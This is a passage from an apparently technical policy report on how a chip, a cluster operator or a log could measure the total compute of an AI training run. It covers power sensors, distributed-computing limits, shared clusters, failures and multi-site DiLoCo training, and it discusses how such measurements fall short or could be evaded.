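Power readings are cruder. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in sensors of more than 70 Nvidia chips and checked some of them against an external meter. They found errors of about 5% in either direction, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts, compared with the 5 watts stated in Nvidia's documentation. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power only a quarter of the time, so it can miss short bursts. In one test, the reported power for the same program ranged from 80 to 200 watts. New readings also appear only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). These gaps probably matter less in a steady run of 249,000 similar steps, because the misses average out, but averaging does not correct a sensor that always reads 5% high.

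The chip also holds its share of the model and the optimiser data in memory. It can log the size and timing of every message on its links, but only for the devices it communicates with directly. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches likewise receive information only about the devices connected to them, and that a server's main processor may not have the layout of the whole cluster.

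### Estimating operations from power

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tried to estimate the number of training operations without looking at the code. The researcher ran 88 workloads on a pair of linked V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Each workload trained a small language model on random tokens, and the models varied in shape. The researcher recorded each chip's power twice a second, along with its memory activity and the traffic between the two chips. The researcher then calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

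A linear formula using all three signals had a median error of 15.1% on workloads held out for testing. Power alone did slightly better, at 12.9%, and a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%. Workloads designed to mislead the estimator made it less accurate.

An error of 10.4% is good for a first attempt on old hardware, and well inside the 30% that the European Commission accepts in developers' own estimates. But the estimator used the combined power of both chips, and the researcher got the true count for comparison by counting one chip's operations and multiplying by two. The number of chips was known because both were in the same workstation. If a third chip elsewhere had been training another copy of the same model and sharing its gradients, the run's total would have been 50% larger, and neither the estimate nor the "true" count would have included the extra work.

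### Two runs with the same local count

Two runs are indistinguishable to a chip if they leave it with the same record. *How Processes Learn* (Chandy and Misra, 1985) builds a theory of knowledge on this relation. A process (here, a chip) knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible run that would leave the process with the same record. If a chip's record fits both a run above the European threshold of 10^25 operations and a run below it, the chip doesn't know whether its own run has crossed the threshold.

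The example run has 256 replicas. Suppose another developer trains the same model, also for 88 days, with only 16 replicas. The tensor groups and pipeline stages stay the same, and each replica still processes 64 texts per step, so the smaller run processes a sixteenth of the text.

| | Example run | Smaller run |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 256 | 16 |
| Chips | 32,768 | 2,048 |
| Tokens in the whole run | 1.67 × 10^13 | 1.04 × 10^12 |
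| Parameters held by one chip | 7.8 billion | 7.8 billion |
| Tensor traffic sent by one chip per step | about 750 GB | about 750 GB |
| Gradient traffic sent by one chip per step | 31.1 GB | 29.3 GB |
| Operations by one chip | 3.05 × 10^21 | 3.05 × 10^21 |
| Total training compute | 10^26 | about 6.3 × 10^24 |

The chip performs the same number of operations in both runs, so any rule that uses only its operation count gives the same total for both and must be wrong about at least one. A more accurate meter would not help. The best compromise is 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is four times too high for the smaller run and four times too low for the larger. The smaller run is below the European threshold, and the larger is ten times that threshold.

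The gap can be wider than a factor of 16. A single replica on 128 chips would bring the total down to 3.9 × 10^23, again with the same count on each chip. With 1,024 replicas, the total would be 4 × 10^26, although that would require a batch of 268 million tokens, larger than developers normally use.

A developer could get the same local count from a more sensible run with a smaller model. This matters because the smaller run might be ruled out as implausible, since it trains a trillion-parameter model on only about one token per parameter, whereas the example run uses nearly 17. With four pipeline stages instead of 16, and 64 replicas, the layout again takes 8 × 4 × 64 = 2,048 chips. The model has 32 layers and 250 billion parameters, and it trains on 4.2 trillion tokens, or nearly 17 per parameter. Each chip still holds eight layers' worth of matrix pieces and does 3.05 × 10^21 operations,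 and the total is still about 6.3 × 10^24.

A fixed limit on each chip doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose every chip had to stop after 10^21 operations on one run. A developer could still reach 10^26 with 100,000 chips, or 3 × 10^26 with 300,000. At the example's rate, each chip in a single eight-chip server would also hit the limit after 29 days, when the server's total was only 8 × 10^21. To stop large runs without stopping small ones, the rule would have to account for the number of chips.

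### Clues in the chip's messages and memory

The operation counts are identical, but the complete local views differ. A program on the chip could look for these differences and try to work out the number of replicas.

Each chip sends 6% more gradient traffic in the larger run than in the smaller, a difference that is easy to measure. But ring traffic per chip levels off as groups get larger, so it soon stops being useful for telling group sizes apart. If the byte count is off by 1%, because of message headers or repeated transmissions for example, a group of 256 chips can't be distinguished from a group of 72 or a million.

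Counting the rounds of the all-reduce works much better. A ring of 256 takes 510 rounds and a ring of 16 takes 30, so a chip that logs each exchange can calculate the exact size of its ring. The amount of optimiser data on the chip gives the same information, because the replicas split that data equally. Each chip stores about 0.4 GB in the larger run and 5.9 GB in the smaller.

The random error in the gradients is also a clue to how many texts the run uses per step. Each replica calculates its gradients from only 64 texts, so they include a lot of error from the choice of texts. Averaging over more texts reduces this error in proportion to the square root of their number. The larger run averages over 16,384 texts per step and the smaller over 1,024, so the error in the larger run's averages is a quarter as big. A chip has both its own gradients and the averages, and by comparing them over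 many steps it could estimate how many texts went into each average. The estimate would be rough because the amount of noise differs between layers and changes during training. To calculate the total compute, the chip would also need to know how much computation the other chips had done on each text.

A program can infer part of a run's layout even from a chip's idle time. In the example run, the forward pass takes 79 slots and each chip works in 64 of them. The 15 idle slots imply a pipeline of 16 stages, if nothing else causes delays. The rounds of the tensor all-reduce similarly show that eight chips share each layer. Together with the factor of 256 implied by the 510 rounds of the gradient all-reduce, these figures give 8 × 16 × 256 = 32,768 chips. So for a simple run, a well-designed program running on a single chip could probably work out the whole layout.

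These clues show the current size of the chip's group, but that is not enough to determine the total. They do not show whether the group was the same size last month. A chip that joined SK Telecom's A.X K1 run when the run grew from eight replicas to twelve would count twelve replicas in every all-reduce it took part in. The clues also do not show how hard the other chips are working, so the program has to assume that each has done as much as the chip it runs on.

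Some chips that contribute to the total never join the all-reduce. For example, developers can generate private training text on separate chips, and that work counts toward the European total. In the earlier example, a model writes 100 samples and trains on the best ten. If separate chips generate those samples, a training chip that measures its own group perfectly would account for only 23% of the total. Reinforcement learning can be split the same way, with one set of chips producing answers and another updating the parameters.

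Certain network switches, including some of Nvidia's, can also remove some of the clues by adding up gradients for the chips. Each chip sends its gradients to the switch once and gets the sums back. In the example, it would send 15.6 GB per step however many replicas there were, and there would be no ring whose rounds it could count. A switch can also pass its sums to a higher switch, which combines them with sums from other parts of the cluster and sends the result back down. The chip has a direct link only to the first switch. It could still measure the noise in the averages, and if the replicas shard their optimiser data, the size of its slice would still show how many replicas share that data.

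### The number of chips reported by software

There is a much easier way for a chip to get the size of its group. When a training job starts, the software tells each program how many participants there are and which position it holds. The program could multiply that number by its own operation count:

32,768 × 3.05 × 10^21 ≈ 10^26.

This is a fair objection to the claim that a single chip can't determine the total. The multiplication gives the right answer if the developer is honest, the work is evenly divided, and the run starts from scratch and stays on one cluster. Many smaller runs come close to meeting these conditions.

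Multiplying one chip's count by the number of chips assumes that every chip did the same amount of work, which is often untrue in large runs. A replacement chip that joined the example run halfway through would have done only 1.5 × 10^21 operations, and multiplying its count would give a total of 5 × 10^25. In a mixture-of-experts model, a chip holding frequently used experts would produce a higher estimate than its neighbour. If the run started from a checkpoint, the estimate would leave out the training already in it. Adding up counts from every chip, instead of multiplying one, can reduce these problems.

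The need for honesty is harder to remove, because software that the developer controls supplies the number of participants. The developer could split the example run into 16 separate jobs of 2,048 chips each and average their gradients with another program. Each chip would receive the correct number for its own job, 2,048, and calculate a total of 6.3 × 10^24. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar attack on limits to cluster size, in which a few tampered devices carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. The tampering could be cheap, since most of the chips would need no modification.

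Cluster management software has a broader view than any one chip and can show an operator how the cluster is configured. But O'Gara and colleagues think it is unclear whether regulators could require such software and rely on it without leaving operators an easy way around it. Data centres also use different network layouts and different suppliers' tools, so one system might not work everywhere. Anything the software reports to the chip is also a claim from outside. The chip can use the ring to check that 2,048 chips are in its job, but not to rule out other jobs.

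### Results from distributed computing

Since at least 1980, computer scientists have studied a purer form of this problem, asking what identical processors in a network can work out about the network as a whole. Dana Angluin proved that year that no single program can pick out a unique leader on rings of any size if the processors are all alike. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarise her argument with a ring of four processors. Those on opposite sides start in the same state and receive the same messages, so their states always match. If one concludes that it is the leader, so does the one opposite, at the same moment.

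Adding up compute more closely resembles the problem in *Computing on an Anonymous Ring* (Attiya, Snir and Warmuth, 1988), which proves that no method for computing a sum on a ring of identical processors can work for two different ring sizes. For example, if every processor in a ring of three and a ring of six holds the number 1, the correct sums are 3 and 6. All nine processors start in the same state and run the same program, so in every round they send and receive the same messages and move to the same new state. If the processors in the small ring stop and answer 3, those in the large ring stop in the same round and also answer 3.

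Replacing each 1 with 3.05 × 10^21 turns this into the problem of finding total training compute, with rings of 16 and 256 replicas. The processors can't find the sum, however many messages they exchange, if they are indistinguishable and haven't been given the size of the ring.

Itai and Rodeh similarly proved that if a method always finishes and gives the right size for a ring of N processors, it gives the wrong size for some ring of 2N. They also showed that letting the processors draw random numbers, so that they are no longer identical, doesn't solve the problem. For any fixed chance of success, however small, a method that always finishes will have a lower chance of giving the right size on some rings.

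The proof starts with a small ring on which the method works, and one sequence of random draws that leads to the right answer. It then builds a huge ring out of many copies of the small one. Somewhere in the huge ring, a stretch of processors will almost certainly draw the same numbers as in the small ring. A processor in that stretch receives the same messages as it would in the small ring, so it stops and announces the small ring's size. The processors can do better if they know the size to within a factor of two beforehand, or if they never have to decide that they have finished. The second option would be awkward for enforcement, because a chip could never treat its answer as final.

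These proofs depend on the processors being identical and having neither names nor information about the size of the network. But real chips have serial numbers, and training software gives each one a position in the job. A chip with a unique name can put it on a message, send the message around the ring and count the steps until it comes back. Itai and Rodeh note that a single distinguished processor is enough to find the size of a ring. The message could also collect each chip's operation count on the way and return with the sum. The theorems therefore show that a chip needs something beyond its own count and a shared program to find the total, such as a set of names or a reliable figure for the size of the group, but they don't prove that real chips are unable to add up their work.

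Chandy and Misra's results allow processors to differ, so they come closer to real clusters. They proved that a process can learn a fact about the rest of the system only by receiving a message, not by doing more work of its own or sending messages. If the fact depends on a distant process, a chain of messages must run from that process to the one that learns it. Knowing the exact total would therefore require a chain from every chip whose count could have been different. If no message from a chip ever reached the others, directly or through intermediaries, that chip could have done twice as much work without changing their records.

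Ordinary training creates many of these message chains. After an all-reduce, each chip's gradients have influenced the averages on every other chip in its group. But the messages contain gradients and partial sums, with no record of the operations that produced them. A chip therefore needs such chains to learn the total, but they are not sufficient.

The theory also leaves out time. Chandy and Misra mention clocks as a possible extension and say that most of their results would not carry over. This matters because a chip can learn the length of its pipeline from idle slots, when no message is arriving. If the local view includes timing, the definition of indistinguishable runs still applies, but the theorem about messages no longer shows that they are the only source of information.

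A chip that receives the figure 10^26 knows the total only if it could not have received the same figure in a run with a different total. If the developer can send any number, the chip cannot learn the total from the message. Signed counts from the other chips would narrow the possibilities, but the chip would then be relying on all of those chips' meters and keys.

### A chip that trains one expert

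*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes enforcing rules on AI chips themselves through a design called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would put each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that could inspect everything going in and out of the chip and block it if necessary. One intended use is to limit the total operations in a training run. On its own, a secure processor could measure little beyond its chip's activity, so the design has the processors attach records of past computation to the results they exchange.

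In an appendix on the design's limitations, Petrie and colleagues describe mixtures of experts as systems of several neural networks that hardly communicate with one another. A chip training one of these networks would have "no straightforward way of knowing" that it was working on part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers could report basic information about their runs, so that a regulator could look for many similar, simultaneous runs.

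The conclusion is right for networks that train separately, but in most current mixtures of experts, the experts are parts of a single model, so the chips that hold them exchange data in every layer that has experts. Kimi K2 has 60 such layers and a width of 7,168. At two bytes per number, sending one token's data to a layer's eight chosen experts on other chips takes about 115 kilobytes, and returning the results takes the same amount. Over 60 layers, a token whose text takes up only a few bytes can require up to 14 megabytes of communication in the forward pass alone.

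A chip with this much traffic on its links has ample evidence that it holds only part of a model, but much less evidence of how large the rest of the run is. In Kimi K2's layout, a chip exchanges expert data with only 15 others, however many copies of the model the run uses. Petrie and colleagues worry about an arrangement more like a developer training several complete networks separately and combining them afterwards. Each chip could then measure its own group correctly, including every replica, but it would receive no messages from the other networks to measure.

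## Several runs sharing one cluster

Most clusters have many users and projects, so a chip seldom works on only one run over its lifetime. Its operation counter keeps rising as it moves from one job to the next.

### How a scheduler assigns chips

A scheduler is a program that decides which chips each job gets and when. A job is a request to run a program on a certain number of chips, and a long training run can consist of dozens of jobs. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of start-up delays in training, counted more than 28,000 jobs in one week on a single cluster at a large organisation. The jobs requested over 700,000 chips in total, an average of about 25 each, so the scheduler presumably assigned the same chips many times.

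Large training jobs usually get whole servers and keep them until they finish. Smaller jobs can take turns on the same chips. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, switches between them every 30 seconds by default, according to *Gang Scheduling*, part of the manual from SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm. Waiting jobs stay in memory, so all the jobs sharing a chip have to fit at once. The example run keeps about 47 GB of parameters, gradients and optimiser data on each 80 GB chip, so a second run of the same kind wouldn't fit.

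Operators can also divide a single chip. Nvidia's documentation describes splitting one into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors and path to memory, so several users can work on it at the same time without slowing each other down.

An urgent job can take chips from a less urgent one, which engineers call pre-emption. Slurm can cancel the displaced job, restart it on other chips or suspend it until the urgent job ends, as SchedMD's *Preemption* explains. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre in which requests from users come first and training jobs get whatever chips are left.

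The chip's counter does not record these decisions. Nvidia's monitoring software collects readings continuously, whichever job is running, and an operator has to match them with the scheduler's records to get figures for each job. This matching can fail when several containers (packaged programs) take turns on a chip, because one of Nvidia's standard tools cannot then link its readings to a particular container, according to the company's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*.

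A chip's count can therefore overstate the chip's own work on a run while understating the run's total. Suppose a chip spends 22 of the 88 days on a run with 2,048 chips and the rest on other jobs. Its counter shows 3.05 × 10^21 operations, four times what it did for that run. The run's total is about 1.6 × 10^24, roughly 500 times what the counter shows.

### One cluster total, two sets of runs

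The example cluster performs 10^26 operations in 88 days. In the original example, all of them are used to train one model. Another developer could use the same cluster to train three models in turn, each on all 32,768 chips for 22 days, and then serve users for the last 22 days. Each model could have 500 billion parameters and train on 8.35 trillion tokens.

| | One run | Three runs, then serving |
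|---|---|---|
| Operations by the cluster | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Operations by each chip | 3.05 × 10^21 | 3.05 × 10^21 |
| Training compute of each model | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Models above the EU's 10^25 | 1 | 3 |
| Models that reach 10^26 | 1 | 0 |

A chip's messages don't show which case it is in. A program that estimated its group's size from idle time and all-reduce rounds would get 32,768 chips in both cases. Multiplying that by the chip's operation count for the whole 88 days would give 10^26 both times, which is four times too high for each of the three smaller models.

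The program would need to detect when one run ended and the next began. It might do this by checking whether the parameters had returned to random values, but they wouldn't if the developer started the second model from the first one's weights, and the third from the second's. Under the European rules the earlier compute carries over, so the third model's total would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations, even though the chips' operation counts would be the same as for three unrelated models.

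### Which work belongs to a run

An operator with complete records still has to define which jobs count toward a total. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, studied an 800-chip Japanese cluster while a single project used it to develop medical language models. They found that 76.9% of jobs ran on one server but used only 1.8% of the chip time. The 3.3% of jobs that ran on 17 or more servers used 73.3% of it.

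Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of all chip time on this cluster, so counting only the jobs that finished would have missed most of it. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers often don't know in advance how many steps a model needs, so they set a high maximum and stop the job when the model stops improving. A cancelled job may therefore have produced the final model, or it may have been an experiment that went nowhere. The scheduler marked 16.9% of jobs as failed, but these mostly broke down early and used only 0.3% of the chip time.

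Restarts raise a different problem, because they can lead chips to repeat work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows ten days of one job on about 1,000 chips, which ran in 28 separate stretches. Some of the interruptions were faults, and others were planned changes to the code. After a planned change, the engineers sometimes went back several steps and repeated them to check that the new code gave exactly the same results. The European rules count work that updates the parameters and leave out failed experiments. A repeated step resembles both, because each pass updates the parameters but the model keeps the result of only one.

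When a model writes answers during reinforcement learning, the chip running it is doing inference, just as it does when serving users. A cluster operator who sorts jobs by activity may record this work as inference, which would make the training total too low.

The choice of definition can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute when experiments were included.

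### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs take up a small part of laboratories' compute budgets. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had disclosed their R&D spending on compute when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the operations used, the likely utilisation and the rental price of chips.

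| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's figure is the least certain, because a large part of it comes from an uncertain estimate for one family of models. Without that family, the share falls to 12.2%. All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher.

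These figures leave out inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, with a larger share going to R&D in 2024. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Adding that to the $5 billion for R&D makes the final runs, at about $500 million, about 7% of its compute spending. If all its chips had a similar mix of work, most of what each chip's counter recorded that year would have come from work other than final runs.

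### Chips that join and leave a run

The set of chips changes even when a run has a cluster to itself. Llama 3.1 had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.3 for a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 chips, with 78% of the interruptions caused by hardware. At this lower rate, the example run's 4,096 servers would have nine or ten interruptions a day and about 830 over the whole run.

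Larger clusters may fail more often than this rate suggests. At this rate, 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Their remedy is to take only the affected replica offline while the others keep training, which they estimate raises the share to 80%. When the replica returns, it copies the current state from other chips and contributes a gradient of zero for that step. The number of replicas doing useful work can therefore differ from one step to the next.

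A replacement chip may join a run with unrelated operations already on its counter. Operators keep spare servers ready, and Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* suggests running low-priority jobs on them until they are needed. Healthy chips can also leave a run. When the cause of a fault is unclear, ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines, because finding the faulty one would leave thousands of chips idle.

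Suppose the operator swapped one server of eight chips after each hardware interruption in the example run. The operator would replace about 5,200 chips, so nearly 38,000 would take part in a run that never used more than 32,768 at a time. Someone who added up the counters of the chips present on the last day would miss about 8% of the operations. Fewer chips would take part if repaired servers came back.

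Each failure also sends the run back to its last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, one of the intervals that Wan and colleagues give as typical, each failure would erase an average of 15 minutes of work. After 830 failures, the run would have repeated nearly nine days of work, adding about 10% to the 88 days. With a checkpoint every four minutes, which Epoch AI estimates was the best interval for Llama 3.1, repeated work would add just over 1%.

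### What a cluster operator can see

The scheduler records each job's user, chips, and start and end times, but to reconstruct a run, an operator also has to know which jobs belong to it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 63-server cluster whose software tracks a training session separately from the containers that carry it out, so the session survives when a container stops. This would connect the pieces of an interrupted run, but only if the user submitted them as one session. A user who wanted a run to look smaller could split it into several sessions.

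Network groups are better evidence, because chips can't average gradients without exchanging data. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that collects records from the communication software on every chip, every 5 to 20 seconds, and shows which chips are taking part in each exchange. They use it to find faults, and in tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. An operator could use the same records to see how large each group is. But Meta, where the tool is used, runs both the cluster and the training software, whereas a cloud company renting out chips may have no access to its customer's software.

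Without these records, the operator can use the traffic counters in the network switches, but these are much less useful on a shared cluster. Konishi and colleagues could not divide their switch counts between jobs. In one case, a six-server job inflated the readings for a 32-server job in the same part of the network.

Power and other physical readings can help distinguish training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip. They then trained a classifier to recognise the training runs. It was right 98.2% of the time, but was much less reliable on some workloads designed to mislead it. It can use physical differences such as the backward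 pass, which inference doesn't need.

On the shared example cluster, such a classifier could pick out the 66 days of training, in which the chips performed 7.5 × 10^25 operations. This figure doesn't prove that every model trained there stayed below 10^26, because the 22 days of apparent serving might have been reinforcement learning or the production of private training text, both of which can count towards a model's total. The classifier also can't divide the 66 days between the three models, since it only detects whether a chip is training.

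A power meter for a whole building gives even less detail, but it doesn't require trusting the operator to run it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm in power use that training produces as chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, which takes less power. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time.

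The meter in these simulations measured the sum of one main workload, with 90% of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, which is a different situation from a cluster split equally between three runs. The method also searches for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, which suits steps lasting about a second. Salpekar and colleagues report steps of about 20 seconds on their largest cluster, and the example run's steps take nearly 31 seconds. For runs like these, the method would have to search for a slower rhythm or detect shorter cycles within each step. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that training was taking place, and the operator would still need other records to calculate a model's total compute.

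### Logging every workload

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies keep those records themselves, so that outsiders can verify that a company has moved compute away from making AI more capable. Each company would log every workload in a database, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Each workload would fall into one of four categories: R&D, inference for customers, inference inside the company, or monitoring. An R&D entry would also identify the code and data, and point to any other jobs the workload started.

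The company would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, classify the work by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

A log like this would solve much of the attribution problem, since it tracks jobs and doesn't depend on a fixed set of chips. It would need changes before anyone could use it for a compute threshold. The R&D entries have no field for the model, so someone would have to add one or trace each model through the code, data and links between jobs. Dean and Larsen classify the answers generated during reinforcement learning as internal inference, but those entries have a field for whether the output feeds into training, which would help to count them in the right total.

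The log would also need to include utilisation. It would show the example run as about 69 million H100-hours, which would fall short of 10^26 operations if utilisation were 35% instead of 40%.

Above all, the log depends on the company recording everything and classifying it honestly. Dean and Larsen think their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error is still large relative to a threshold. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Six per cent of that is about 105,000 H100 equivalents, enough to complete the example run in four weeks. Among Dean and Larsen's main worries is compute from outside the company, which they think could distort the figures without anyone explicitly lying.

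## One run on several clusters, at once or in sequence

Even a perfect log of one cluster understates the total compute used to train a model that also trained elsewhere. Developers now spread some of their largest runs over several data centres at once, and also move models between clusters from one stage of training to the next.

### Replicas at different sites

The usual reason for using several sites is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* cites forecasts that the largest runs will need five-gigawatt data centres by 2030, and five gigawatts is about enough to power New York City. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building the company's second training site so far from its first. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) adds cooling and names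 Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on networks between regions.

Even when each site holds whole replicas and exchanges gradients only once per step, the traffic between sites is heavy. Suppose the developer of the example run puts 128 replicas at each of two sites. The chips at each site add up their own gradients, and then the sites swap the sums, which are 2 TB each at two bytes per parameter. With a step every 31 seconds, the link has to carry about 520 gigabits a second in each direction. It has to be faster than that to keep the chips from waiting, because the gradients are complete only near the end of a step.

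Distance also causes delay. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) report in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that light in optical fibre takes 43.2 milliseconds to cross the United States and return. They think such a delay would be hard to overcome in standard training, but it hardly matters for one exchange every 31 seconds. With tensor parallelism, however, a chip in the example run takes part in 2,048 all-reduces per step, and waiting out the one-way delay of about 22 milliseconds for each would take 44 seconds, longer than the step itself.

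*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes training the largest, Ultra, in several data centres. The chips in each group of 4,096 split the model between them, and the groups used data parallelism with one another. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also describes training across several data centres, with groups of 8,960 newer chips. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) describe the same arrangement in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. In both Gemini runs, one controlling program directed all the chips, so it had information about the whole job that no chip had.

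The sites that trained the first Gemini may have been fairly close together, though Transformer notes that it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. Patel and colleagues describe three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away.

OpenAI spread GPT-4.5 over several clusters because no single one had enough compute. "We had to go to multicluster training," said Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, in a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes. Microsoft's Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 with a direct connection to the one in Wisconsin, and a Microsoft manager described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Google Cloud now advertises a network that can connect 134,000 of its chips in one data centre, or more than a million across several sites, into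 a training cluster. These are descriptions of capacity, not finished runs. Some developers still rely on one very large installation. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents a gigawatt-scale supercluster as the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models.

### Synchronising every few hundred steps

Sites can train together over much slower links if they combine their work less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which every site starts from the same parameters and trains alone for a few hundred steps on its own share of the data. Each site then calculates the change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, a second optimiser applies the average to the shared parameters, and every site starts the next round from the result.

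For example, one parameter might start a round at 10 and end it at 9.2 at one site and 9.6 at another. The changes are −0.8 and −0.4, which average −0.6, so simple averaging would set the shared value to 9.4. DiLoCo's second optimiser also uses the changes from earlier rounds, so it might set the value to 9.3 if the parameter had been falling in those rounds.

If each round had 500 steps, the two halves of the example run would swap their 2 TB every four and a quarter hours instead of every 31 seconds. Average traffic would fall from 520 gigabits a second to about one.

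Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a 150-million-parameter model with eight groups of chips and rounds of 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of compute. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps per round than with 50.

Later estimates are less favourable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses experiments from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A developer could make up for this with more operations, which would bring the model's total above that of an equally capable model trained in one place.

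DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer collects the model one fragment at a time, combines the versions from whichever learners are ready, and sends back the updated fragment with a global step number. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, so each learner must report its token count.

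The syncer therefore receives much of what it would need to estimate the compute of that stage, while the learners receive very little of it. A learner can use the global step number to help determine when training is over, but not to work out how many other learners there are or how much work they have done. Both can vary a lot. In one set of experiments, the Google team started with four learners and temporarily went up to as many as 16 when spare chips were available. The total number of operations stayed the same, but the run with 16 finished in 62% of the time. In another experiment, the team mixed two generations of chips, and the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest.

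*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. In separate tests of model quality, the two methods scored almost the same (64.1% and 64.4% respectively), but the models were small. One of the larger tests used 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^22 operations, which is 0.3% of the European threshold. The paper presents the method as one of several that Google is exploring for larger models.

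Methods of this kind make it harder for a chip to work out the size of its run. Suppose the example run used DiLoCo at four sites with 64 replicas each. The gradient all-reduce and the averages whose random error a program could measure would cover only the 64 local replicas. The program would find 8 × 16 × 64 = 8,192 chips and calculate a total of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the real figure. Every 500 steps, the parameters would change in a way that the local gradients didn't explain, so the program could infer that other sites existed, but it would be much harder to work out how many.

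Some groups use similar methods to train models on scattered machines over the ordinary internet. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, took about 6 × 10^22 operations to train. Its machines typically trained for 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes synchronising. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such pre-training runs used about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models, and thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. They could still reach the lower legal thresholds. The largest active network Epoch AI found was doing 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, enough to reach 10^25 operations in about four months.

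### What a checkpoint records

A run can also use several clusters one after another, which needs no special network. The developer saves a checkpoint on the first cluster, copies it to the second and resumes training there.

The example model's 2 TB of weights are enough to use it but not to resume training smoothly. In *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, Wojdyla (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter for a common training set-up. Two of those bytes are for gradients, which a checkpoint saved between steps can leave out. The other 14 bytes per parameter come to 14 TB.

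| Part of the checkpoint | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 16-bit numbers | 2 TB | The forward and backward passes |
| Weights in 32-bit numbers | 4 TB | Adding up changes too small for 16-bit numbers |
| Two running averages per parameter | 8 TB | The optimiser's choice of how far to move each parameter |
| Step number and settings | Tiny | Continuing the planned schedule |
| Position in the data | Tiny | Avoiding text that the run has already used |

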